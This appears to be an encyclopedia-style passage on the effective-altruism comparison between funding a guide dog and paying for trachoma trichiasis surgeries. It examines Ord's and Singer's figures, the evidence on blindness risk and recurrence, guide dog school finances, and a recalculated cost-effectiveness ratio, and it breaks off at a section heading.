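# The Guide Dog and Trachoma Surgery Comparison

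## The comparison as Ord and Singer stated it

The guide dog and trachoma surgery comparison is an argument about how to choose between charities. A donor with about $40,000 to spend on fighting blindness can train one guide dog for one blind person in the United States, or pay for eyelid surgery on hundreds or thousands of people in poor countries who have trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. The philosophers Toby Ord of Oxford and Peter Singer of Princeton made the comparison famous in March 2013, Ord in an essay on global health spending and Singer in a TED talk. Both argued that the surgeries do far more good. The comparison became a standard illustration in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

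Trachoma is a contagious bacterial eye infection. According to Giving What We Can, which Ord founded, it often passes from child to child and from child to mother, especially where water is scarce, flies are common and families live in crowded conditions. Repeated infection over years scars the inside of the eyelid until the lid turns inward and the lashes scrape the eyeball. Doctors call this late stage of the disease trichiasis. It causes intense pain, and the scraping scars the front of the eye, which leads to irreversible blindness, typically between the ages of 30 and 40. The surgery in the comparison treats trichiasis by turning the edge of the eyelid outward so that the lashes no longer touch the eye.

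Cost-effectiveness is the amount of benefit that a unit of money produces. Comparing it across illnesses requires a common unit, which in global health is usually the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. A year lived with a disability counts as a fraction of a DALY, depending on the disability's severity. In an example from Ord's *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (2013), someone who dies five years early, after ten years of deafness, has lost 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. A health programme is cost-effective when it averts many DALYs for each $1,000.

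### Ord's $40,000 budget

The Center for Global Development, a policy research organisation, published Ord's essay on March 8, 2013. Near the start, Ord asks the reader to imagine having $40,000 to spend on any way of fighting blindness. Training a guide dog and its new owner costs about that much. Ord calculated from a 2006 reference work on health priorities that surgery to reverse the effects of trachoma in Africa costs less than $20 per patient cured. The same budget could therefore provide one person with a guide dog or cure "more than 2,000 people of blindness".

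Ord reasons that if people have equal moral value, the surgeries are more than 2,000 times better than the dog, and choosing the dog wastes about 99.95 percent of the value that the money could have produced (1 − 1/2,000 = 0.9995).

Ord called the example simplified and then unrealistic, for three reasons. Few funders could choose between these two options, because most must spend in one rich country or in a designated group of poor ones. Funders also have many options, not just two. The most important reason to Ord was that real options usually do different kinds of good, so nobody can compare them directly. Guide dogs and eyelid operations both relate to blindness, while malaria nets and hip replacements address different problems.

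Ord introduces the DALY to solve that last problem, then moves from the guide dog example to five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS. He takes these from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), the 2006 work that also supplied his trachoma price. The least cost-effective is surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies AIDS. Drug treatment for people with the virus is about 50 times as cost-effective as that surgery, and preventing transmission from mother to child is five times as cost-effective as drug treatment. Condom distribution roughly doubles the figure, and education for high-risk groups such as sex workers roughly doubles it again. Overall, education is 1,400 times as cost-effective as the surgery.

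The gap is wider still across all 108 interventions with estimates in DCP2, which range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. Moving money from the worst to the best would multiply the benefit by 15,000, and moving it from the median to the best would multiply it by 60. If a funder split a budget equally among all 108, the top fifth would produce 80 percent of the benefit.

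Ord knew that these were estimates and that the true spread might be narrower. He argued that even if the best interventions were only a tenth as good as they looked and the worst were ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150. He made the same argument about the DALY, which is a rough measure. Reasonable people can disagree about how bad deafness is, and this may change a figure by as much as a factor of two, but that hardly matters when the options differ by a factor of a hundred.

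Ord uses the guide dog as an opening illustration in the essay. He concludes that funders should search the whole range of interventions and put most of their money into the very best. That conclusion rests on the spread in cost-effectiveness across the DCP2 interventions, and it would stand without the guide dog example.

### Singer's range

In *The why and how of effective altruism*, Singer (2013) kept the guide dog but left out DCP2. He was speaking to people who might give away some of their own money. Ord had conceded that health budgets rarely allow a choice between an American and an African patient, but Singer's audience did have that choice, because a private donor can give to either.

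Singer credited Ord with calculating that some charities are hundreds or even thousands of times more effective than others, and gave guide dogs as an example. He said that providing a guide dog is good, but that a donor has to think about what else the money could do. Training the dog and the recipient costs about $40,000. Curing a blind person who has trachoma costs "somewhere between 20 and 50 dollars" in a developing country. The same money could therefore provide a guide dog for one blind American or cure between 400 and 2,000 people of blindness.

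Singer's range of 400 to 2,000 cures doesn't quite match his prices. At $20 a person, $40,000 cures 2,000 people, the top of his range. At $50, the highest price he mentioned, it cures 800. It would cure only 400 if the price were $100. The slip makes his lower bound more cautious than his prices required.

Singer's talk has drawn more than 2.3 million views on TED's website, and it brought the comparison to a much wider audience than essays on health budgets reach. By November 2013, Kutsch (2013), in *Why should donors give to guide dog schools?*, had quoted the line about 400 to 2,000 people to fellow members of a mailing list for guide dog users.

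Singer (2015) used the comparison again in *The Most Good You Can Do* and credited Ord in an endnote. Ord wrote of curing people of blindness, but in the endnote Singer describes Ord's $20 as a price "for preventing blindness". He adds that he has been more conservative, and he reports two higher prices. The Fred Hollows Foundation, an eye-care charity, said it could restore a person's sight for $25. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that $100 spent on surgeries averts between 1 and 30 years of blindness, plus a further 1 to 30 years of poor sight. Singer repeated GiveWell's warning that the sources behind its figure were too unclear to justify much confidence. The $100 figure is also consistent with the 400 people in his talk, though he did not mention it on stage.

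The post *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) objected that trachoma surgery can prevent blindness but cannot cure it. Singer quoted that endnote in a comment on the post and agreed that he had misspoken in the talk. He used to speak about cataract surgery, which does restore sight, and thought he might have carried over the word "curing" from there. By then he usually gave a range of 400 to 1,600 cases of blindness prevented for the price of one dog, or $100 to $25 each. He added that the point would be just as strong at 400, "or even 40".

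Singer's book also compares fighting trachoma with funding a new wing for an art museum. Fifteen years of blindness is 5,475 days. Singer argues that a visitor who would not accept 54.75 days of blindness in exchange for seeing the new wing agrees that a donation against trachoma does more good than one to the museum. Since 54.75 is a hundredth of 5,475, he is weighing a hundred visitors against each case of blindness. This argument requires comparing the value of art with the value of eyesight. Much of the guide dog comparison's appeal is that it seems to avoid this step, because both donations go to people who are blind or in danger of going blind.

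### Older and newer versions

The comparison is older than March 2013. *Revisiting Guide Dogs and Blindness Prevention* (2023), a blog post on its history, reproduces a passage that Giving What We Can put on its website in 2011 or earlier. According to the passage, a guide dog and its training cost around $50,000, and the same money would cure enough people of blindness from trachoma "to prevent a total of 2,600 years of blindness".

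That is a much weaker claim than Ord's in 2013, although the numbers look alike. Dividing $50,000 by 2,600 gives about $19 for each *year* of blindness prevented, whereas Ord's figure of just under $20 is for each *person* cured. At Ord's price, $50,000 would cure about 2,500 people, so the two versions agree only if each person is spared about one year of blindness. If each is spared fifteen years, as in Singer's museum example, the older text implies that the price of a dog would help about 173 people.

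Another variant used cataract surgery instead of trachoma surgery. The blog post *Charity Variance* (2012) compared a $50,000 guide dog with a $25 cataract surgery, using the charities' own prices, which again gives a ratio of 2,000 to 1. Its author guessed that the comparison was originally Ord's. The author did not trust the ratio, because charities tend to quote average or even best-case costs, while a donor needs to know what one more donation would achieve. The author suspected that the gap would be closer to 100 to 1 with good figures for that.

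Before his essay's 2013 publication, Ord (2012) had already argued from the 15,000-fold spread in *Considering cost-effectiveness*, five pages of a Center for Global Development report on how governments and donors set health priorities. The report's editors, Glassman and Chalkidou (2012), looked for the same sort of contrast within single countries. In *Priority-Setting in Health*, they pointed out that only 44 percent of Indian children aged one to two had all their vaccinations, while India's national public hospitals subsidised open-heart surgery. The version of Ord's essay written for Giving What We Can has the same dog and surgery figures as the 2013 publication, but the two differ on the cost of eradicating smallpox, which is $400 million in one and $1.5 billion, in 2013 dollars, in the other. The essay appeared again in October 2019 as a chapter of the collection *Effective Altruism: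 Philosophical Issues*.

Other writers have since changed the prices, the description of the benefit or what they count. On another page, Giving What We Can counts operations instead of people, with over a thousand trachoma surgeries for the cost of one dog. *Global Health*, in O&G Magazine, puts the cost of the dog at $50,000 and separates the two diseases, saying that the donor can help prevent blindness from trachoma or restore sight to people with cataracts. In his New Statesman article *Can generosity go too far?*, Baggini (2015) compared Singer's price for saving someone from going blind with British prices for a guide dog, £32,400 to train the dog and its owner and £12,800 to support them afterwards.

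### The argument in premises

Neither Ord nor Singer laid out the reasoning step by step. Ord gives the prices and says that people have equal moral value. His ratio of 2,000 treats one dog and one cure as equal units, so it relies on the unstated assumption that a surgery helps its patient at least as much as a dog helps its owner. *Charity Variance* states a similar assumption for cataracts, that curing blindness in one eye is about as good as providing a trained dog. Singer gave the prices and the totals, and told the audience that he thought it was clear which was the better thing to do.

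Let N be the number of trachoma surgeries that the price of one guide dog buys. Ord put N above 2,000, and Singer in his talk put it between 400 and 2,000, both on the understanding that each surgery cures one blind person. The argument then runs:

1. A guide dog costs about $40,000.
2. The same sum buys N trachoma surgeries.
3. Each surgery does at least as much good as one guide dog.
4. People count equally, and benefits to different people add up.

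Therefore the surgeries do at least N times as much good as the dog, and a donor who wants to fight blindness should fund them first.

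## What trachoma surgery does and what it costs to prevent blindness

Ord's figure of more than 2,000 people assumes that trachoma surgery costs less than $20 per person and that each operation cures one person of blindness. The price was about right for The Gambia in the late 1990s. The surgery stops the eyelashes from damaging the eye further, but it doesn't cure blindness, and only some patients would have gone blind without it.

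### From infection to blindness

Trachoma scars the conjunctiva, the thin membrane that lines the eyelids. Rajak, Collin and Burton (2012), in *Trachomatous Trichiasis and its Management in Endemic Countries*, explain that infections get shorter and milder with age, but the scarring keeps worsening for decades. Eventually the scarred inner layer of the upper lid pulls the edge of the lid inward, and trichiasis begins.

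Trichiasis is painful but does not always lead to blindness. Many people live with it and pull out their own lashes, usually with locally made forceps. Blindness comes from damage to the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Lashes scratch it, bacteria can infect it, and it clouds over. A corneal transplant could in principle replace the clouded tissue, but hospitals in these regions can rarely offer one, and four of the seven grafts in one series were rejected. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Trachoma* (2026) describes blindness from the disease as "difficult to reverse".

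In the standard operation, the surgeon cuts through the full thickness of the upper eyelid, about 3 millimetres above the edge and parallel to it. The surgeon then uses three stitches to tilt the lower strip outward so that the lashes point away from the eye. Nurses and other health workers do most of these operations, usually after two or three weeks of training. The operation does not treat the cornea, so any dense scar already there generally remains.

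Curing trichiasis, preventing blindness and restoring sight are therefore three different outcomes. Surgery often cures trichiasis, at least for a time. It prevents blindness only in patients who would otherwise have gone blind and whose lashes stay away from the eye. It restores very little sight. Rajak and colleagues report gains of about one line on an eye chart, perhaps because the eye waters less and the surface of the cornea heals. In *Impact of Trichiasis Surgery on Quality of Life*, Habtamu, Wondie and colleagues (2016) tested 980 Ethiopian patients before surgery and a year later. The number who counted as blind fell from 57 to 40. Some patients may have regained useful vision, but a fall of 17 among 980 patients is far less than one case of blindness cured per operation.

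### Where the $20 came from

In an endnote, Ord gives the source of the trachoma price as page 954 of DCP2, with a cost of $7.14 per surgery and a cure rate of 77 percent. That page holds a table by Cook, Frick and colleagues, in *Loss of Vision and Hearing*, the DCP2 chapter on eyes and ears. Dividing $7.14 by 0.77 gives only $9.27. The rest of Ord's figure comes from counting two eyes:

2 × $7.14 / 0.77 = $18.55

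An infectious-disease doctor, who disclosed being married to Ord, explained this in a comment on *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*. The doctor took $7.14 to be the price for one eye. Cook and colleagues write only "per village-based surgery", which could mean one eye or one patient. Doubling the price to cover both eyes is the cautious choice, and it reduces the number of cures $40,000 would have paid for from about 4,300 to about 2,150.

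DCP2's price of $7.14 per operation, in 2004 dollars, is almost certainly what each operation cost in The Gambia, $6.13 in 1998 dollars, adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 16 percent between 1998 and 2004, which would raise $6.13 to about $7.10.

Cook and colleagues attribute the cure rate to a 2004 paper that their text describes as an evaluation of cataract surgery. It more likely comes from *A Controlled Trial of Surgery for Trachomatous Trichiasis of the Upper Lid* (1992), which reports on 384 eyelids in Oman, with check-ups about 9 and 21 months after surgery. The success rate at 21 months was 77 percent, and the DCP2 table describes its figure as a cure rate "over two years". The table cites a 1992 paper by the same lead researcher as the source for an antibiotic, so someone probably mixed up the references.

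If so, the 77 percent is a real result, but it measures whether lashes touch the eye, not blindness. The $18.55 is then the cost of curing one person's trichiasis in both eyes, assuming Gambian surgeons do as well as those in the Omani trial.

Cook and colleagues class trachoma surgery as tertiary prevention, meaning that it repairs damage and halts further damage. They judge that preventing a case of blindness this way costs fairly little, but only "assuming that the eyelid correction prevents blindness". Ord's essay left out that assumption and described the patients as cured of blindness.

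### The cost of preventing one case

Three numbers determine what it costs to prevent a case of blindness. Let C be the cost of surgery per patient, p the chance that the patient would go blind without it, and r the chance that trichiasis comes back afterwards. Out of 100 patients, 100 × p would have gone blind, and surgery gives lasting protection to a share (1 − r) of those. So:

cost per case of blindness prevented = C / (p × (1 − r))

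The number needed to treat, or how many people surgeons must operate on to prevent one case of blindness, is 1 / (p × (1 − r)). Ord's figure fits the formula with C = $14.28, r = 23 percent and p = 100 percent, so it is the correct cost of preventing blindness if everyone with trichiasis goes blind without surgery.

The formula is an approximation. It treats every recurrence as a complete failure, which understates the benefit of surgery, because sometimes only a few lashes return and surgeons can operate again. It also overstates the benefit by treating every lasting cure as complete protection, although Rajak and colleagues note that the cornea sometimes clouds over despite successful surgery. Finally, it assumes that p and r are unrelated. Severe trichiasis is more likely to recur after surgery, and if it is also more likely to cause blindness, surgery fails most often in the patients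 at greatest risk of going blind.

In 2009, four years before Ord's essay and Singer's talk, GiveWell's *Surgeries performed vs. cases of blindness prevented* called it "plain wrong" to treat the number of surgeries as equal to the number of cases of blindness prevented. GiveWell looked for the share of people with trichiasis who eventually go blind but could not find it, so it ran the calculation with 50 percent and again with 5 percent. Both calculations used a price of $20 to $60 per surgery and a recurrence rate of 50 percent, based on a literature review that put recurrence as high as 40 to 60 percent.

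An addendum by Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replaced the guesses with a rough estimate. About 10 million people had trichiasis, and between 1 and 3 million were blind from trachoma. Karnofsky inferred that 10 to 30 percent of trichiasis cases end in blindness, so preventing one case of blindness takes 6 to 20 surgeries.

| Estimate | Cost of surgery | Chance of blindness without it | Recurrence | Cost per case prevented |
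|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's price, both eyes | $14.28 | 100% | 23% | $18.55 |
| GiveWell, higher risk | $20–60 | 50% | 50% | $80–240 |
| GiveWell, lower risk | $20–60 | 5% | 50% | $800–2,400 |
| GiveWell's addendum | $20–60 | 10–30% | 50% | about $130–1,200 |

Karnofsky's method probably underestimates the risk of blindness. It compares people who are blind today with people who have trichiasis today, but some who can still see will go blind later. Blind people also tend to die sooner, which removes them from the count. Cook and colleagues cite surveys in which blind people's risk of death was 1.5 to 4.1 times as high as other people's.

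### The argument over the figures in 2017

In May 2017, Giving What We Can was quoting the same $100 estimate from GiveWell that Singer had put in his endnote. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs*, published that month, traced the estimate to a 2009 page where GiveWell warned that it had done no thorough cost-effectiveness analysis and that readers should treat the figures "with extreme caution". Singer had passed on a similar warning, but Giving What We Can had left the warnings out.

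In the comment where he admitted the slip over "curing", Singer defended the price by citing DCP2 as its source. The author replied that the 77 percent refers to trachoma, not blindness, which is essentially correct. The author also argued that DCP2 was unreliable because GiveWell had found major errors in it, and concluded that nobody had grounds to claim that $40,000 could prevent 400 cases of blindness, or even 40.

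GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports five mistakes in the spreadsheet behind DCP2's published estimate for treating intestinal worms, $3.41 per DALY averted. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43. GiveWell reasoned that an independent expert would have caught these mistakes, so probably none had checked the estimate. It therefore had less confidence in DCP2's figures in general, though it hadn't examined the others in the same depth.

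The doctor married to Ord called this "guilt by association". Mistakes in a deworming spreadsheet don't carry over to a different chapter, and the trachoma price came directly from a primary source. The doctor was right about the price, a measured cost that barely changed between the source and the table. The reference for the cure rate, however, looks like a slip that careful checking would have caught. The biggest uncertainty is the chance that a person with trichiasis goes blind, for which the DCP2 table gives no figure.

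The doctor largely agreed with the critics on that question. Ord's $20 had to be multiplied by the number needed to treat, meaning the number of patients treated for each case of blindness prevented, and no good data showed whether that number was 1, 2, 10 or more. The doctor thought it was probably closer to 2 than to 10, and mentioned an ophthalmologist who had treated trichiasis in Ghana and believed that it always causes blindness. To be safe, the doctor was comfortable saying that about $100 prevents one case, which allows for roughly five operations at $18.50 each, with both eyes treated in each operation.

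The author then added a note to the post saying that Singer's claim was not nearly as inaccurate as the post had made it seem, and labelled the earlier reply to Singer as containing mistakes. This conceded a little too much, because the doctor's $100 figure is five times Ord's price and was a judgement by someone with relevant expertise, offered without data on how often trichiasis leads to blindness.

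### Evidence on blindness and recurrence

Some of that data existed by 2017. Ngondi, Reacher and colleagues (2007), in *The epidemiology of low vision and blindness associated with trichiasis*, surveyed a district of southern Sudan where trichiasis surgery was unavailable, so they could see what happens without treatment. Of 319 people with trichiasis, who were of all ages and averaged 37, 11 percent were blind and 35 percent had low vision. The risk rose steeply with age. Of the 43 people aged 60 or over, 16 (37 percent) were blind, and everyone aged 65 or over had low vision or was blind.

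The lifetime risk therefore depends on how long people live with the disease. The 11 percent figure underestimates p because many of the younger people in the survey would have gone blind later. The 37 percent figure is a better estimate for patients who reach old age, but many die before then, and the figure comes from only 43 people. Neither figure supports the view that trichiasis always causes blindness.

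In The Gambia, corneal scarring appeared or worsened over one year in 60 of 167 people with trichiasis, and 8 of 88 people developed visual impairment or blindness. Another 21 people moved into a better category of vision, perhaps partly because they had got used to the eye chart, so the yearly figures are noisy. Patients who had surgery did no better on corneal scarring than those who didn't. This is weak evidence against the operation, since only 34 people had it and a year is a short time in this disease. But it does show that the case for surgery preventing blindness rests mostly on how the operation is thought to work, with little direct measurement to support it.

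Rajak and colleagues found recurrence rates in trachoma regions ranging from 7.4 percent one year after surgery to 62 percent after three years. Much depends on the surgeon. In one Gambian study, individual surgeons' recurrence rates ranged from 0 to 83 percent.

The largest recent trial, the Maximizing Trichiasis Surgery Success trial (MTSS), had more encouraging results. It randomly assigned 4,914 patients in southern Ethiopia to one of three versions of the operation, according to the National Eye Institute's *Two common surgeries equally effective for treating blinding condition of the eyelid* (2024). About 17 percent of eyelids had trichiasis again by the last check, 12 to 18 months after surgery. The rate was below that average for the two standard versions, because the third, which placed the cut higher on the lid, did worse.

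Ordinary programmes can do much worse than trials. Aboe, Joof and colleagues (2022), in *The Gambia has eliminated trachoma as a public health problem*, report that field researchers there found trichiasis in 46 percent of the operated eyes they assessed. An ophthalmologist then retrained some of the surgeons. The price in Ord's figure also came from The Gambia. At the Gambian recurrence rate, curing one person's trichiasis costs about $26 instead of $18.55, before any allowance for patients who would never have gone blind.

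With this evidence and GiveWell's surgery cost of $20 to $60, the formula gives a cost of about $65 to $1,010 per case of blindness prevented. The low figure comes from a $20 surgery, a 37 percent risk of blindness and 17 percent recurrence, and the high figure from $60, 11 percent and 46 percent. Middling values of $40, 25 percent and 30 percent give about $230. All of these figures rise if GiveWell's price covers only one eye, since nearly four-fifths of the people with trichiasis in the Sudanese survey had it in both. The doctor's $100 is possible, but towards the optimistic end of the range.

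A surgical programme in Burma provides a rough check on the formula. Rajak and colleagues report that the programme spent an average of $193 per case of visual impairment prevented over 30 years, falling to $41 in the last ten. Visual impairment includes low vision, so preventing a case of blindness must have cost more. If blindness made up about a quarter of visual impairment in Burma, as it did in southern Sudan, the cost per case of blindness prevented would be roughly $800 over the 30 years and $170 over the last ten, both within the formula's range.

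### Fewer patients, and a benefit the formula leaves out

All of these prices are old, and the disease has become much rarer since. The Trachoma Coalition's *Global progress towards trachoma elimination continues, WHO reports* (2026) says that 1.2 million people needed trichiasis surgery in March 2026, down from 2.8 million in 2016 and 7.6 million in 2002. Health services treated 98,829 people for trichiasis in 2025, and about 80 percent of the surgeries took place in Ethiopia. At that rate, treating the existing cases alone would take about 12 years, well past WHO's 2030 target for eliminating trachoma as a public health problem. WHO's *Namibia eliminates trachoma as a public health problem* (2026) announced on December 2 that Namibia had become the 35th country to reach that goal.

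Patients probably cost more to reach as they become scarcer. In The Gambia, community workers often went door to door to find them. Even when surgery and transport were free, only 18 to 66 percent of patients had the operation in the studies that Rajak and colleagues reviewed. A price that covers only the operation leaves out the cost of finding and persuading patients.

The formula also undervalues surgery by leaving out the pain it ends. Habtamu and colleagues interviewed 1,000 Ethiopians with trichiasis before free surgery and reached 980 of them a year later. On 100-point scales, scores for vision-related quality of life rose by 19 to 42 points, and scores for general quality of life rose by 5 to 17. People without trichiasis from the same neighbourhoods showed no such improvement. The study had no group of patients who went without surgery, and patients may have answered more favourably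 because the team that arranged their free operation was interviewing them. Still, the largest gain relative to the spread of scores was in eye symptoms, where an operation that stops lashes from scraping the eye should help most. Patients' scores improved whether or not their vision did, so surgery seems to help even people who would never have gone blind.

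## What a guide dog costs and gives, and the ratio recalculated

Ord's $40,000 price for a guide dog is based on estimates from three American guide dog schools, which he gives in an endnote. These charities breed and train the dogs, then teach blind people to work with them. Guide Dogs of America estimated $19,000 for training the dog, or $38,000 including teaching the recipient. Guiding Eyes for the Blind estimated $40,000 for both, and The Seeing Eye estimated $50,000. Ord's figure is near the bottom of that range, which makes the comparison more favourable to the dog.

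The cost used in the comparison was also a little low by the time the comparison became famous. In November 2013 Paul Sullivan of the New York Times reported a cost of $45,000 to $60,000, which covers about two years of boarding and training and the weeks in which the dog and its new owner learn to work together. Guide Dogs of America's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from about 2009, put the cost at "approximately $38,000 or more", and its *Facts at a Glance* (2022) put it at $60,000. Guiding Eyes for the Blind (2026) asks donors for $50,000 to sponsor one dog "from birth to career".

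### What the schools spend on each team

These are prices for donors, and the averages in the schools' accounts are much higher. Guiding Eyes for the Blind spent $27.7 million on its programmes in the year to September 2025 and graduated 137 dog-and-handler teams, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is about $202,000 per team.

The Seeing Eye is cheaper, at about $99,000 per new team. It had created 18,166 teams by September 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), and 18,704 two years later, according to *The Annual Report 2025*. Its *Financial Statements* (2026) show programme spending of $53.5 million over those two years, in which it created 538 teams.

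Both averages include support for people who already have a dog, so they don't measure the cost of one more. Guiding Eyes had about 867 dogs at work, and its veterinary hospitals alone cost $10.3 million. If we count only its spending on instructing students and training dogs, each new team still costs about $77,000.

Part of the expense comes from dogs that never guide anyone. Sullivan reported that about 45 percent of the dogs the schools breed don't qualify, mostly because of health or temperament. At The Seeing Eye, volunteers returned 418 grown dogs for training in the 2023 fiscal year, and 223 graduated as guides. The school kept another 44 for breeding. Guiding Eyes took 253 dogs into formal training in 2025 and graduated 137, though some of those dogs began training the year before. Some dogs that don't become guides still go on to police detection work or become service dogs for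 people with other disabilities.

### What another $40,000 buys

An average cost is total spending divided by the number of teams. A donor needs to know the marginal cost, which is the extra spending required to produce one more team than the school would have produced anyway.

The marginal cost can be well below the average. A school that already has kennels, vets and a breeding colony doesn't have to pay for them again when it trains an extra dog. Volunteers also do much of the work. Guiding Eyes has more than 2,000 of them, and some raise puppies at home for 12 to 16 months. Guide Dogs of America's *Giving Opportunities* (2020) priced puppy raising, from eight weeks old to the start of formal training, at $5,000. If a school has applicants waiting and instructors with time to spare, and lacks only money, $40,000 could plausibly pay for a whole extra team.

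Some of the largest schools do not look short of money. Sullivan wrote that The Seeing Eye and Guide Dogs for the Blind, a Californian school, each had an endowment of more than $200 million, while most of the dozen American schools depended on donations for their running costs. The Seeing Eye's investments have since reached $392 million, enough to cover about 11 years of operating expenses. Guide Dogs for the Blind (2024) held $432 million. Guide Dogs of America is far smaller, but its *Annual Report* (2025) shows $17.5 million of income, including investment gains, against $8.7 million of spending. The school placed 58 dogs that year, 21 of them guide dogs.

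According to The Seeing Eye's *Financial Reports*, every dollar of a gift supports programmes, because the endowment pays for fundraising and administration. But if the school would have trained the same number of dogs without the gift, the gift only leaves more money invested. The Seeing Eye draws about 4.3 percent of its investments each year, so an extra $40,000 would provide roughly $1,700 a year. At the school's average spending per team, that would pay for one more team about every 57 years.

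This problem is older than the comparison. Dietz (1999), in *Huge Surplus Amassed by Guide Dog Charity*, reported that Guide Dogs for the Blind had spent $21 million the year before and had nearly $24 million left over. It graduated 354 students and did not fill all its classes, so it was short of students rather than donations. Its managers replied that they were protecting the school against investment losses and expected demand to grow. Guide Dogs of the Desert, a small school near Palm Springs, California, struggled every year to cover spending of just under $1 million.

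Money can also expand a school's capacity over time. Guiding Eyes reports rising demand and broke ground on a new training centre in the 2025 fiscal year to serve more people. Still, a $40,000 donation to a rich school may not provide a dog to one more blind person.

### What a dog adds to a white cane

Most people who get a guide dog could already get around without one. Matney (2004) explains in *Another Perspective on Guide Dogs and Training Centers* that most schools expect applicants to have some skill with a cane. Matney had used a cane for sixteen years and a dog for nearly three. The dog helped Matney move safely, while Matney found the address, chose the turns and decided when to cross the street. The benefit of a dog is therefore the improvement over travelling with a cane, which is smaller than the improvement over staying at home.

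For some people that difference is large. Jennifer Murray told Sullivan that "the white cane wasn't cutting it" once she had a young son, and that she felt she was putting pressure on her family. Ed Bordley, a government lawyer on his fifth dog, said that strangers grab people who use canes and steer them about. As a student at Harvard, he relied on his first dog to find a path between snowbanks and parked cars. On the first day Cliff Aaron walked to work in Manhattan with a dog, it stopped for no apparent reason, and then he felt the wind of a bicycle passing his face.

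Other blind people don't want a dog. Wannop writes in *Seeing eye dog?*, a December 2025 commentary in the Philadelphia Inquirer, that only 5 percent of blind or severely visually impaired people have one. A dog needs a suitable home, a vet within reach and regular practice. Some drivers and restaurants turn guide dogs away despite the law, and passers-by distract the dogs. Wannop produced rock concerts for a living, and concerts are too loud for a guide dog. A cane costs perhaps $30 or $40 over a couple of years, and free navigation software can supplement it. The people who apply for dogs presumably expect to gain the most from them, so Wannop's objections are better evidence of a dog's value to blind people in general than of its value to its actual owner.

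Wirth and Rein (2008) surveyed American schools and estimated that a guide dog costs $40,598 over eight working years, in 2006 dollars. Acquiring the dog accounts for $35,536 and looking after it for the rest. They also estimated savings of $21,568, because owners need less paid care and less help from family and friends. This leaves a net cost of $19,030, or $2,379 a year. SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses health technology, lists the study in *Guide dogs for people with vision loss*.

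If that is right, a dog saves other people more than half of what it costs. But Wirth and Rein calculated the savings from earlier studies and their own assumptions. They did not follow owners and measure how much less care the owners needed, and they called for more research to check the result. The savings also leave out most of what Murray and Bordley valued, such as confidence and dignity.

Eight years is probably a little long for a dog's career. Sullivan reported eight to ten years, but The Seeing Eye's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an average of seven to eight, and Guide Dogs of America gave six to eight. Dogs at Guiding Eyes start work at 22 months and retire at eight to ten years old, so the newspaper's figure may be the age at retirement rather than the length of the career. If a school's size is fairly stable, dividing the number of dogs at work by the number of new teams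 a year gives a rough estimate of career length. The result is about six years at Guiding Eyes and five at The Seeing Eye, perhaps lower because some partnerships end early.

### The ratio recalculated

The first correction is to count cases of blindness prevented instead of operations. At Ord's figure of $20 per case, the $40,000 price of a guide dog would prevent 2,000 cases. At $100 per case, it would prevent 400. It would prevent 174 at $230, the middle estimate from the later evidence on blindness and recurrence, and only 33 at $1,200, roughly the top of the range in GiveWell's 2009 addendum.

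This still treats one case of blindness prevented as equal to one dog. A better unit is a year of blindness relieved. Let c be the cost per case prevented and Y the years of blindness that each prevented case averts. Let s be the share of the burden of blindness that a dog relieves, and W the number of years it works. Then:

ratio = (40,000 / c) × Y / (s × W)

If each prevented case averts 10 years of blindness and a dog relieves half the burden of blindness for 8 years, the dog relieves the equivalent of 0.5 × 8 = 4 years, and every ratio rises by a factor of 10 / 4 = 2.5. These inputs are illustrative, and the half share in particular is a guess.

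| Cost per case prevented | Cases prevented for $40,000 | Ratio in years of blindness relieved |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| $100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| $230 | 174 | 435 |
| $1,200 | 33 | 83 |

One correction thus lowers the ratio, and the next raises it. On these inputs, the dog would be as cost-effective as the surgeries only if preventing a case of blindness cost $100,000, more than 40 times GiveWell's most pessimistic figure of $2,400.

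The inputs could be wrong in either direction. The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Ratio at $230 per case | Ratio at $1,200 per case |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 435 | 83 |
| A dog costs $100,000 | 1,087 | 208 |
| A dog relieves a tenth of the burden | 2,174 | 417 |
| A dog works for 6 years | 580 | 111 |
| Surgery averts 5 years of blindness per case | 217 | 42 |
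| Savings on care cut the dog's cost by 53% | 204 | 39 |
| Blindness would have begun 10 years later, with benefits discounted at 3% a year | 314 | 60 |

The most influential input, s, also has the least evidence behind it. If a dog adds only a little to what a cane already provides, s might be a tenth or less, and the ratio rises back to Ord's range even at $230 per case. If a dog transforms its owner's life, as it seems to have done for Murray, s could be well above a half. A high s wouldn't weaken the argument much, though, because even a dog that removed the whole burden of blindness would only halve the ratio.

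The savings on care go to families and public budgets, so the donor still has to find the full $40,000. Subtracting them only from the dog's cost would also be unfair to surgery, which can spare relatives from having to look after someone blinded by trachoma. The delay before blindness is a fairer objection. A dog helps its owner at once, while an operation may prevent blindness that would have begun years later, or that the patient would not have lived to experience.

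Some omissions are harder to put into the formula. It doesn't count a dog's companionship or the relief that a handler's family feels. It also leaves out the volunteers' unpaid time, which would make the dog look more expensive if someone had to pay for it. The price of surgery, too, often leaves out the cost of reaching patients.

The ratio's largest omission is probably the pain that surgery ends. At the same middling values as before ($40 per operation, a 25 percent risk of blindness and a 30 percent chance that the trichiasis returns), the price of one dog pays for 1,000 operations. About 175 of them prevent blindness. The ratio gives no value to another 525, which permanently stop the lashes from scraping the eyes of people who would have kept their sight anyway.

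## Whether the moral conclusion follows

Singer thought his point would be just as strong if the price of a guide dog prevented only 40 cases of blindness. That is a fair worst case, since $40,000 prevents about 40 cases at about $1,010 each, the top of the range from the later evidence. But people have drawn several conclusions from the comparison, and some need a much larger ratio than others.

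### How large the ratio has to be

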